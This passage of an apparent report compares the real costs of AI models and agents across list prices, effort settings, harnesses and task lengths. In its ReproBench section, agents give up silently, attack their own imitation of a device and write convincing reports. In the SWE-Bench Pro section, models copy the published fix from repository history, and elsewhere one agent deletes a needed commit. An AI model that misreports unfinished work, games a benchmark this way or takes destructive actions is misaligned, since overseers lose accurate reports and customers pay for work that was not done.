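The relative spread doesn't always seem to be 1.34. In the enterprise study, ten runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on one productivity task cost $0.46 on average, with a standard deviation of one cent, or about 2%. Ten runs of Opus 4.8 on a revenue task averaged $13.87, with a standard deviation of $6.44, or 46%. In the UK cyber tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the hardest network cost more than three times as much as its cheapest, while we would expect about 1.6 times with a spread of 1.34. One unusually quick run isn't enough to show that the spread is different there,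 but it would be unwise to apply a figure from coding tasks that cost about a dollar to attacks that last 15 hours.

Even a wide spread matters less to someone paying for many runs. A factor of 1.34 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30% for one run. If the runs are independent, the total for 100 of them has a standard deviation of about 3%.

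## List prices against actual bills across model families

A list price gives the cost of a token, but a bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If two models use the same mix of token types, and all of one model's prices are the same multiple of the other's, then

ratio of bills = ratio of list prices × ratio of tokens used.

A model at half the list price costs more in total if it uses more than twice as many tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks, which gives 28 pairs of models and 336 comparisons. In 32% of the comparisons, or about 108, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. For example, Gemini 3 Flash has a list price 80% lower than GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more over all the tasks.

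Those figures come from the May 2026 revision, which added agent tasks. The first version, from March, used nine sets of single questions and found 55 reversals in 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. If those nine sets still produced 55 reversals in the revision, about 53 of the 84 added comparisons were reversals, so on agent tasks the model with the higher list price had the lower bill more often than not. This is a rough inference, because at least one of the eight models also changed between the versions.

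The March figure also depends heavily on one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one of the eight that ran without extended reasoning, so its bills were very small. Going by the costs that Chen and colleagues list for each task, Haiku was involved in 25 of the 55 reversals. Among the other seven models, 30 of 189 comparisons (16%) were reversals. In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku, which has a higher list price. The largest gap that Chen and colleagues highlight between two models that both used extended reasoning is about sixfold.

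### Reasoning tokens priced at zero

On one competition maths problem, Gemini 3 Flash cost more than GPT-5.2 despite its lower list price, because it used far more reasoning tokens. Both models answered correctly, and their visible answers were about equally long, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Including the visible answers, GPT-5.2's 1,023 output tokens cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million, and Gemini's 12,335 cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

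To test whether reasoning causes reversals in general, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill in the first version with reasoning tokens priced at zero:

recalculated cost = input × its price + (output − reasoning) × the output price.

With reasoning priced at zero, the average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8, and the total fell from 55 to about 16. The rest of each bill covers the question, which is nearly the same length for every model, and a fairly short answer, so the order of the bills mostly follows the order of the list prices. No customer can buy reasoning at that price, so the test only shows where the difference in use came from.

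The amount of reasoning also varies when a model answers the same question again. Chen and colleagues gave three models the same 60 maths problems six times each. GPT-5 Mini used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one attempt at a problem as on another. That was the largest of 180 such ratios, and the average was 2.6. The maximum was 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's bills therefore varied least, although they were the most surprising compared with its list price.

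### From single questions to agent tasks

In the March version, each model read a question once and the researchers used no caching. Input makes up much more of an agent's bill because the agent rereads earlier text as it works. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), where agents bid in a long series of auctions, input typically made up more than 90% of the estimated cost without caching. Caching lowers that share, but pricing reasoning at zero would probably still remove fewer of the reversals between agents than between models answering single questions.

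The May revision adds a second cause, the number of turns, which matters more for agents. On the same request, one model may take ten times as many turns as another. Costs in Kumar's coding runs grew with the number of steps to the power 1.23, and at that rate ten times the turns would cost about 17 times as much. Chen and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to estimate how much turns and reasoning each contributed. The method adds the possible causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the total.

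List price is still a good guide to actual cost when it differs between models by much more than token use does. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) had five models do one small software task. Four of them used almost the same number of tokens, with medians between 74,755 and 83,600, but their median costs ranged from 0.85 cents to 9.2 cents because their prices differed. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operated a computer for simulated users, the average cost ranged from $0.26 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $3.26 for Kimi K3, and followed the price per token more than the number of steps. When prices differ tenfold, someone choosing between models can usually tell from the list price which will be cheaper, but when they differ only twofold, it is worth measuring the actual costs.

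### Cost per task at Artificial Analysis

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the average cost per task of most leading models. According to its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks, with both models at their highest effort setting, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol, cost about the same and scored two points higher. Astra also matched Claude Fable 5's score at less than half the cost per task, although those two models had the same list prices for input and output.

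On the company's Intelligence Index, which covers a wider range of work, Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol and scored the same. At the same prices, the two models had cost about the same per task on the other set of tasks.

Claude Opus 5 is a useful comparison because its input, cached and output prices were all half those of both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts its cost at $17.79 per task on AA-Briefcase, a set of long knowledge-work projects, against $22.30 for Fable 5. In *DuoCook* (2026), a test based on a cooperative cooking game, Opus 5 cost $4.61 per game and Astra $5.41. Dividing the ratio of bills by the ratio of prices shows how much more or less each model used, with each kind of token weighted by its price:

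| Models compared | Test | Ratio of list prices | Ratio of bills | Implied ratio of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding Agent Index | 2.5 | about 1 | about 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol | Intelligence Index | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 to Claude Fable 5 | Intelligence Index | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 to Claude Fable 5 | AA-Briefcase | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
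| Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra | DuoCook | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.7 |

In every row, the model with the higher list price used fewer tokens, and the gap in actual cost was smaller than the gap in list price. In no row did the model with the higher list price clearly cost less.

A bill can also rise when prices fall. Anthropic kept Fable 5's input and output prices for Claude Fable 5.1 and cut the price of cached reads by 75%. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on the Intelligence Index, 20% more than Fable 5, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without the price cut, it would have cost about $5.16 per task.

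The latest releases have narrowed the differences in list price among the top models. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The *Coding Models Index* lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2, the only model that scored higher. GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices are 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, but its price for cached reads fell by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40. If cache writes still cost 25% more than fresh input, the $6.40 run from the start of this report would now cost $4.04, a saving of 37%. The same tokens would cost $3.50 with Fable 5.2, because its cached reads cost $0.20, but which model is cheaper in practice depends on how many tokens each one uses.

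GPT-6.2 Sol looks like the best bargain among the November releases. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the list price and roughly 15% of the cost per task. In Artificial Analysis's plot of score against cost that month, only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were on the frontier, where no other model was both cheaper and better. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was not on it. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the newer Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

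Open-weight models can be far cheaper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports costs of under $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $0.26 to $0.58 for GLM-5.2. On one group of business tasks, Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03, and their scores differed by 12 points. An Artificial Analysis chart posted by the software developer Willison shows a later version of DeepSeek V4 Flash costing about $0.028 per task, roughly a tenth of the cost of models with similar scores.

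Figures from different months can't be ranked together, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tasks. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* now lists the model at $10.85 per task with a score of 50, compared with $3.76 and 66 in September. According to the company's *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, its coding index averages three attempts at each task, and the costs include cache discounts and cache writes. These costs don't apply to people who pay for a subscription.

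Most of these "actual" costs are estimates that testers get by multiplying recorded tokens by list prices. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) rebuilt its costs from token counts because the dollar amounts in its logs didn't consistently cover every model call. Such estimates can be too low. For one open-weight model in DuoCook, the researchers checked their account balance before and after each game. The real charge was higher than the list price implied because the service routing their requests sometimes chose a more expensive provider.

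### Thirteen configurations predicting experiments

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, published costs with error bars for long scientific tasks. An agent receives the description of a real laboratory experiment and has up to eight hours to rank the candidates, such as 13 chemical additives, by the result that the laboratory measured. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Thirteen configurations each attempted 100 public tasks once. The costs below are averages over the runs that produced a ranking:

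| Configuration | Tasks scored | Score | Input read, millions of tokens | Mean cost per run | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 | 0.254 | 13.0 | $0.22 | $0.19 to $0.25 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98 | 0.239 | 15.4 | $0.64 | $0.56 to $0.72 |
| HY4 Preview | 100 | 0.245 | 15.1 | $1.67 | $1.32 to $2.15 |
| Doubao Seed Evolving | 100 | 0.315 | 14.8 | $3.51 | $2.95 to $4.16 |
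| Qwen3.8 Max | 98 | 0.227 | 10.7 | $4.26 | $3.51 to $5.08 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 95 | 0.296 | 15.9 | $4.61 | $3.89 to $5.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 5.1 | $9.59 | $6.99 to $13.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 0.393 | 20.7 | $9.80 | $8.57 to $11.09 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 0.308 | 34.0 | $12.55 | $10.37 to $14.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 25.6 | $24.11 | $19.67 to $28.85 |
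| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 0.421 | 10.8 | $36.42 | $24.81 to $49.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 35.4 | $37.44 | $31.59 to $43.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 100 | 0.409 | 30.4 | $65.91 | $53.22 to $79.84 |

On the 27 public tasks that all thirteen configurations completed, mean costs ranged from $0.22 to $48.44, a factor of 220. The amount of text each configuration read varied only sevenfold, so most of the difference comes from prices. DeepSeek read 2.6 times as much as Astra at medium effort and cost about 2% as much. GPT-6.1 Sol read slightly more than Astra at max effort and cost about a fifth as much, which matches the ratio of their list prices.

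Cached reads usually dominate the cost of long runs, but Fable 5.1 is an exception. It read less than half as many tokens as Opus 5.5 and still cost more. At list prices, rereading roughly 8.6 million tokens from the cache cost about $2 per run, while storing the other 2.2 million cost about $27. Anthropic's advertised large discount on rereading therefore applied to a small part of the bill.

Bills for individual runs vary far more than these intervals might suggest. For Astra at max effort, the interval implies a standard deviation of about $68 for one run, slightly more than the average bill. Much of that variation presumably comes from differences between tasks, but each configuration ran only once per task, so those differences can't be separated from variation between repeated runs of the same task.

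Tu and colleagues also recalculated every bill without the cache discount. Mean costs rose 3.2-fold for Fable 5.1 and 9.5-fold for DeepSeek, which had taken 99% of its input from the cache. DeepSeek would still have cost only about $2 per run. With normal billing, the frontier consisted of DeepSeek, Doubao, Astra at medium effort and Opus 5.5. Without the discount, all four stayed on the frontier and Sonnet 5.5 joined them, so the choice of good-value configurations doesn't depend much on the discount.

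Raising Astra's effort from medium to max multiplied the cost of the same task by a median of 5.3 without improving the average score, which was 0.022 lower at max effort (95% confidence interval from 0.074 lower to 0.031 higher). A small benefit is still possible, but it would cost a customer an extra $56 per run. Output, including all the reasoning, made up about a quarter of the bill at max effort, so most of the extra money went on storing and rereading text.

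### Low bills from runs that gave up

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have fewer scored tasks in the table because Anthropic's safety filter for biological risk stopped them on 56 and 69 of the 100 public tasks. Those refusals cost very little. Fable's 100 runs cost $1,158 in total, or $38.60 for each of the 30 runs that produced a ranking. Dividing by all 100 runs would give $11.58 per run and make Fable look cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol.

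An agent can also give up without announcing it. In He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBench*, agents received only the reference number of a known security flaw in a device such as a home router. They had to find the device's software, get it running on another computer and trigger the flaw. Five models attempted 30 flaws three times each, and 369 of the 450 runs left usable cost records:

| Model | Runs with records | Mean cost | Minimum | Maximum | Mean tokens | Mean time |
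|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | $1.92 | $0.12 | $10.86 | 4.2 million | 13 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 | $1.62 | $0.00 | $4.71 | 4.9 million | 25 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1.25 | $0.00 | $8.58 | 1.2 million | 4 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | 2.3 million | 12 minutes |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 87 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | 3.1 million | 17 minutes |

The last two cost nothing because their providers offered them for free, so their zeros aren't evidence of efficiency. The minimum and maximum cover all 30 flaws, so the 90-fold gap for Sonnet reflects both differences in task difficulty and variation between repeats. A spending limit in the prompt isn't reliable. The instructions set a budget of $5 per run, but the maximums for Sonnet and GPT-5.5 exceeded it.

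GPT-5.5 had the lowest average bill of the three paid models, even though its tokens were the most expensive. They averaged about $1.01 per million, compared with $0.33 for GLM-5.2. He and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's short runs to giving up early on difficult tasks. If it had used as many tokens as GLM-5.2 at its own average price, it would have cost about $5 per run.

GPT-5.5 had a lower average bill than GLM-5.2 but cost more per success. GLM-5.2 triggered the flaw on the real software in ten runs, GPT-5.5 in three and Sonnet 4.6 in two. Dividing each model's recorded spending by its successes gives about $11 for GLM, $23 for GPT-5.5 and $74 for Sonnet. These figures are rough, since all three of GPT-5.5's successes were on the same flaw, as were both of Sonnet's, but they are enough to show that GLM was cheaper per success than GPT-5.5.

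Some of the runs in which the agent gave up would have looked finished to a customer. In 45% of all runs, the agent attacked its own imitation of the vulnerable device instead of the real one, and often wrote a convincing report. For one flaw in Xiaomi devices, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the real software was unavailable and never tried to download it. In the other run, it tried and found the software on Xiaomi's public servers.

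## The same model at different effort settings and in different harnesses

The cost of running a model also depends on the effort setting and the harness. In Science Prediction Universe, raising GPT-6 Astra from medium to max effort made a task cost about five times as much. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of effort across eight models and four benchmarks, changing only the effort setting. Two of the benchmarks consist of single questions in maths and science. The other two test agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

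### Extra effort on tasks that low effort already solves

Sun and colleagues first compared costs on the tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort couldn't improve the success rate. Across models and benchmarks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, but most ratios were much smaller. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to extra high effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

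On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's mean cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, while its average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls. Input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, and output charges from about $0.10 to $0.64. Input accounted for nearly half of the increase, and most of that input was text the agent had already seen.

Switching reasoning off can also lengthen runs. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Its input charge rose from 0.2 cents to 2.6 cents, and that increase exceeded the saving on reasoning.

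These ratios leave out the harder tasks, which are the reason to pay for effort in the first place. On all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, higher effort usually helped:

| Model | Reasoning off | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
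| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 75.3% |

Sonnet 5 did as well with reasoning off as at extra high effort, but much worse at low effort. Any ranking of these four models depends on the effort setting used.

Another problem with the SWE-Bench Pro figures is that the published test environment contains the project's later history, including the correct fix. Sol looked up that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra high, so some of the extra spending went toward copying the answer. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's score at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its score at low effort. Five of the eight models still did better at their highest setting than at their lowest reasoning setting, although 44 tasks are too few to measure the gains well. On the tasks that each model always solved, the highest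 setting still cost 1.8 to 26 times as much.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

Sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort setting that they had solved at their lowest.

Some failures look like the result of too much reasoning on an easy task. On a task about removing secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting but failed at max effort. At max, it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the test required.

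But each agent task ran only once per setting, and an agent rerun at the same setting also fails some tasks it had solved and solves some it had failed. If high and extra high effort were equally good, the 13 tasks whose results changed would split at least as unevenly as eight to five about 58% of the time.

Sun and colleagues therefore also analysed DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four published runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained seven between high and extra high effort. Chance can still produce losses and gains under this stricter rule. If a task has a 20% chance of success in each run at both settings, it will count as lost about 24% of the time and as gained equally often. A split at least as uneven as 12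 to seven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Sun and colleagues also say that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance.

Benchmark rules may also cause some of the losses. Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits, which slower runs are more likely to hit, and on SWE-Bench Pro a working fix that cost more than $5 counted as a failure.

A higher-effort run can fail a task that a cheaper, lower-effort run solved, but there is no good evidence here that higher effort makes a model worse at particular tasks. The evidence that higher effort raises cost is much stronger. On DeepSWE's always-solved tasks, the mean cost rose with every step up in effort for all five models tested.

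### Starting low and escalating after a checked failure

As an alternative to a fixed setting, Sun and colleagues propose starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the first attempt fails a check. If the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

expected cost = cost at low effort + (1 − p) × cost of a retry at high effort.

Suppose a run costs $0.50 at low effort and $2.00 at high effort, and the policy is to retry failed low-effort runs at high effort. If the low-effort run succeeds 60% of the time, the policy costs an average of $1.30 per task, which is cheaper than always using high effort. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, the policy costs $2.10. In practice, the retries will probably cost more than the average high-effort run, because the tasks that fail at low effort are harder.

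On Terminal-Bench, escalation raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17% compared with always using the highest setting. (These rates cover slightly fewer tasks than the table above.) Escalation saved money for four of the eight models. The other four solved more tasks but cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost rose by 88%.

The higher success rates are less impressive than they look, since escalation allows two attempts and the fixed setting only one. Sun and colleagues calculated the results from runs they had already made, counting a task as solved if either attempt succeeded, so escalation could never score below the highest setting. A fairer comparison gives every policy a second attempt after a failure, which they did with the DeepSWE runs. The costs per success below are calculated from their results:

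| Model | Low, then low: solved | Cost per success | Low, then extra high: solved | Cost per success | Extra high twice: solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | $1.04 | 57.1% | $0.54 | 70.6% | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | $1.75 | 64.6% | $2.62 | 72.0% | $3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | $2.83 | 76.8% | $4.94 | 79.9% | $7.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | $8.69 | 59.0% | $18.63 | 64.2% | $27.43 |
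| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7% | $9.07 | 57.5% | $9.56 | 61.5% | $9.98 |

Two attempts at the highest setting solved the most tasks for every model. Two attempts at the lowest setting had the lowest cost per success for every model except Luna, which hardly ever succeeded at low effort. Escalation falls in between, and whether it is worth the money depends on the value of a solved task. For Sol, switching from two low attempts to escalation costs about $12 per additional task solved, while switching from escalation to two attempts at extra high costs about $70 per additional task.

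Escalation requires a reliable way to tell whether the first attempt worked. Here the benchmarks' own tests provided one, but a customer who asks for a market analysis has no such test. The first attempt must also be reversible, because the retry starts from a clean copy, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Asking the model to choose its effort setting from the task description avoids both requirements, but it was not consistently better than choosing at random.

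If someone is waiting for the result, time can matter more than the bill. Valuing that person's time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, Sun and colleagues estimate that escalation saves 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, compared with 4.8% on the bill alone. This assumes the person does nothing else during the run.

### Effort as a term of the contract

Moon (2026) argues in *The Price of Thinking* that a customer buys a dated contract whose terms include the model, the effort setting, the output limit and the price list. Customers who don't choose an effort setting still pay for the default, which differs between companies. According to the documentation that Moon collected, the default is medium for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and high for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5. A comparison of these models at default settings would therefore run OpenAI's models at medium effort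 and Anthropic's at high effort.

Moon also tested whether setting effort to high, the default, gives the same result as leaving the setting out. The documentation describes the two as the same effort level. Sonnet 5 answered 30 competition maths problems five times each way. Calls with the explicit setting cost 8.0 cents on average, compared with 7.0 cents without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Accuracy was nearly the same, with 139 of 150 answers correct with the explicit setting and 137 without it.

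Moon doesn't establish why the costs differed. The provider may treat the two requests differently, or the difference may be due to chance, which alone produces an interval that excludes zero about one time in twenty. The calls with the explicit setting also always went first in the queue, so order could be another explanation. Moon tested single questions, so the 15% difference may not carry over to agents. It is still a good reason to set the effort level explicitly and record it.

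### Three harnesses and seven models

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) kept the model and tasks the same and changed the harness. They used Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also attempted the other 447. Liu and Han also reran tasks with nothing changed, which most such studies do not do.

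On the 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%. No harness was best for every model. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over the four models, and a true average difference of more than 2 points is unlikely. That bound applies only to this pair of harnesses. For individual models, eight of the 12 differences between two harnesses were within 5 points.

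There were two exceptions, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses on the larger set. It cuts off any response longer than 32,000 tokens and doesn't ask the model to continue. This ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, based on two runs of each, but they were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

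Costs varied more. These are the mean costs per run on the 45 hard tasks. For GLM-5.3 Flash, HY4 Preview and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they average two passes over the tasks:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Most expensive ÷ cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash (yuan) | 1.95 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| HY4 Preview (yuan) | 2.64 | 3.67 | 2.02 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (yuan) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
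| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (yuan) | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (dollars) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

Liu and Han trace the differences to the instructions and tool descriptions sent at every step, the history the harness keeps, and the number of steps. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions took up about 16,600 tokens per step, against 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code also kept more of the model's own text. Its average run took 88 steps with 75,000 input tokens each, or 6.6 million in total, while OpenCode's took 55 steps with 35,000 each, or 1.9 million. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 runs, at 4.28 yuan per success, and OpenCode in 36 of 90, at 1.36 yuan per success, so the extra spending improved the success rate little, if at all.

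The harness with the shortest instructions isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its growing history meant it used the most input tokens of the three harnesses.

Some studies report larger gaps. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold difference between harnesses in tokens per solved task, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. The study used only 50 tasks. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the Nanobot harness averaged 38 requests per task with GPT Sol, compared with 9 to 15 in the other harnesses. It cost nearly three times as much as one of them and completed fewer tasks in full.

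A harness can also change success rates a great deal when the model can see only a little text at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of visible text. A version of the harness that shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. This doesn't conflict with Liu and Han's result, because their models could see far more text.

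### A vendor's 41% saving

*The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new harness from the company Writer cut the average cost of a task by 41% compared with its previous one, from $0.21 to $0.12. The researchers, who work for Writer, ran 22 office tasks on six models in both harnesses. The saving ranged from 33% to 61% across the models, and task quality stayed about the same, at 0.81 compared with 0.78.

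The drop in cost for all six models is decent evidence that the new harness is better than the old one. But the old harness was easy to improve on, because it sent a 49-kilobyte set of instructions again at every turn. The costs were also calculated without cache discounts, which would have made those repeated instructions much cheaper. The tasks were short, with a median of 48 seconds in the old harness.

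The token counts probably leave something out, because they are hard to reconcile with the dollar figures. The old harness used an average of 14,200 tokens per task at $0.21, which is nearly $15 per million tokens, or about the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens alone. Yet Ali and colleagues write that input accounts for nearly all of an agent's bill. The instructions alone would also take roughly 12,000 tokens per turn, so 14,200 tokens would barely cover one turn.

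They also conclude that the harness affected cost more than the choice of model did. That is true of these six models, whose costs in the old harness ranged only from $0.16 to $0.25. The conclusion wouldn't extend to the configurations in Science Prediction Universe, whose costs differed 220-fold.

### A shared harness or the maker's own

If every model in a comparison runs in the same harness, differences in score and cost are easier to attribute to the models. The tasks, tools, time limits, spending limits and internet access should match too. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 runs, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Scores from those runs would have mostly reflected how often each model family looked up the answer.

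Matching the effort setting is harder, because "high" means different things at different companies and some models don't offer every level. It makes more sense to run each model at several settings and compare scores at equal cost.

The effect of an effort setting also depends on the harness, so a setting that is good value in one harness may not be in another. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), the same method of controlling effort saved much more with Claude Sonnet 5 in DeepSeek's harness than in Claude Code. Liu and Han found that switching off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but made no clear difference in the other two harnesses.

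One reason to test each model in its maker's harness is that many customers will use it that way. Another is that makers can tune the model and harness together. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's runs lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A shared harness may also favour some models. Testing every family in OpenCode would penalise Qwen3.8-27B for a limit on response length that has little to do with its coding ability.

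There is little evidence so far that models solve more tasks on average in their makers' own harnesses. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 private coding tasks twice in each harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, which works with many companies' models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference is significant, but with so few tasks, either harness could still have an advantage of several points. In Liu and Han's test, DeepSeek's own harness had 21 successes on the 45 hard tasks, within the range of the other three harnesses.

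However, the makers' harnesses may be cheaper. A success in deepagents cost about 1.2 times as much as one in the maker's harness with GPT-5.5, and an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus 4.8. The Opus figure is uncertain because 58 runs, 33 in Anthropic's harness and 25 in deepagents, left no usage record. Depending on how the unrecorded spending divides between the two harnesses, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3. Arjmandi also corrected an earlier version of the costs because the logging software had counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. For example, a run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cache reads or writes, was logged as 1,950. The double counting and a second pricing error had inflated the costs of deepagents five- to eightfold.

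The evidence is mixed on whether changing the harness changes how the models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in each maker's own harness and in OpenCode, running each of 36 tasks three times. The models ranked in the same order in all three setups. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse rankings within a benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and harness and found that the best harness for each model depended on the type of task, but each task ran only once, so some of those differences are probably noise.

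*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of similar strength. Liu and Han found that changing the model changed twice as many outcomes as changing the harness, but their models varied widely in strength, from small open-weight ones to Claude Opus 5.5. The harness could still decide the order among nearly tied models.

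The most informative design is to run each model at least twice in a shared harness, which gives better evidence about the models, and at least twice in its maker's own harness, which gives better evidence about the products. A company that has already chosen a harness only needs to test the models in that one.

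## Reliability as tasks get longer

An agent can have a good average and still be a poor choice for work that must succeed every time. On τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs but had only about a 25% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, *Beyond pass@1*, 2026). If every request had been equally hard and the runs independent, eight successes in a row would have happened only 2% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats this kind of gap between the observed and expected rates as a quick check for conditions that repeated runs share, such as the difficulty of the task.

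Those requests take a person minutes. To study longer work, Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 2 hours or more. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. Stronger models have since replaced most of the ten, and the study included no closed commercial models.

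### Four measures of reliability

The reliability decay curve is defined as pass^k plotted against task length, but the curves in the paper plot pass@1. They show how the average success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not how often all three runs succeeded.

The graceful degradation score gives a run partial credit. Each task has three to six parts with weights that add up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the parts the run gets right. In one database task, finding the cause of a slowdown is worth 0.25, a working fix 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. A run that does only the first two scores 0.60.

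The variance amplification factor compares how much success rates vary from task to task:

VAF = variance of pass@1 across longer tasks ÷ variance of pass@1 across shorter tasks.

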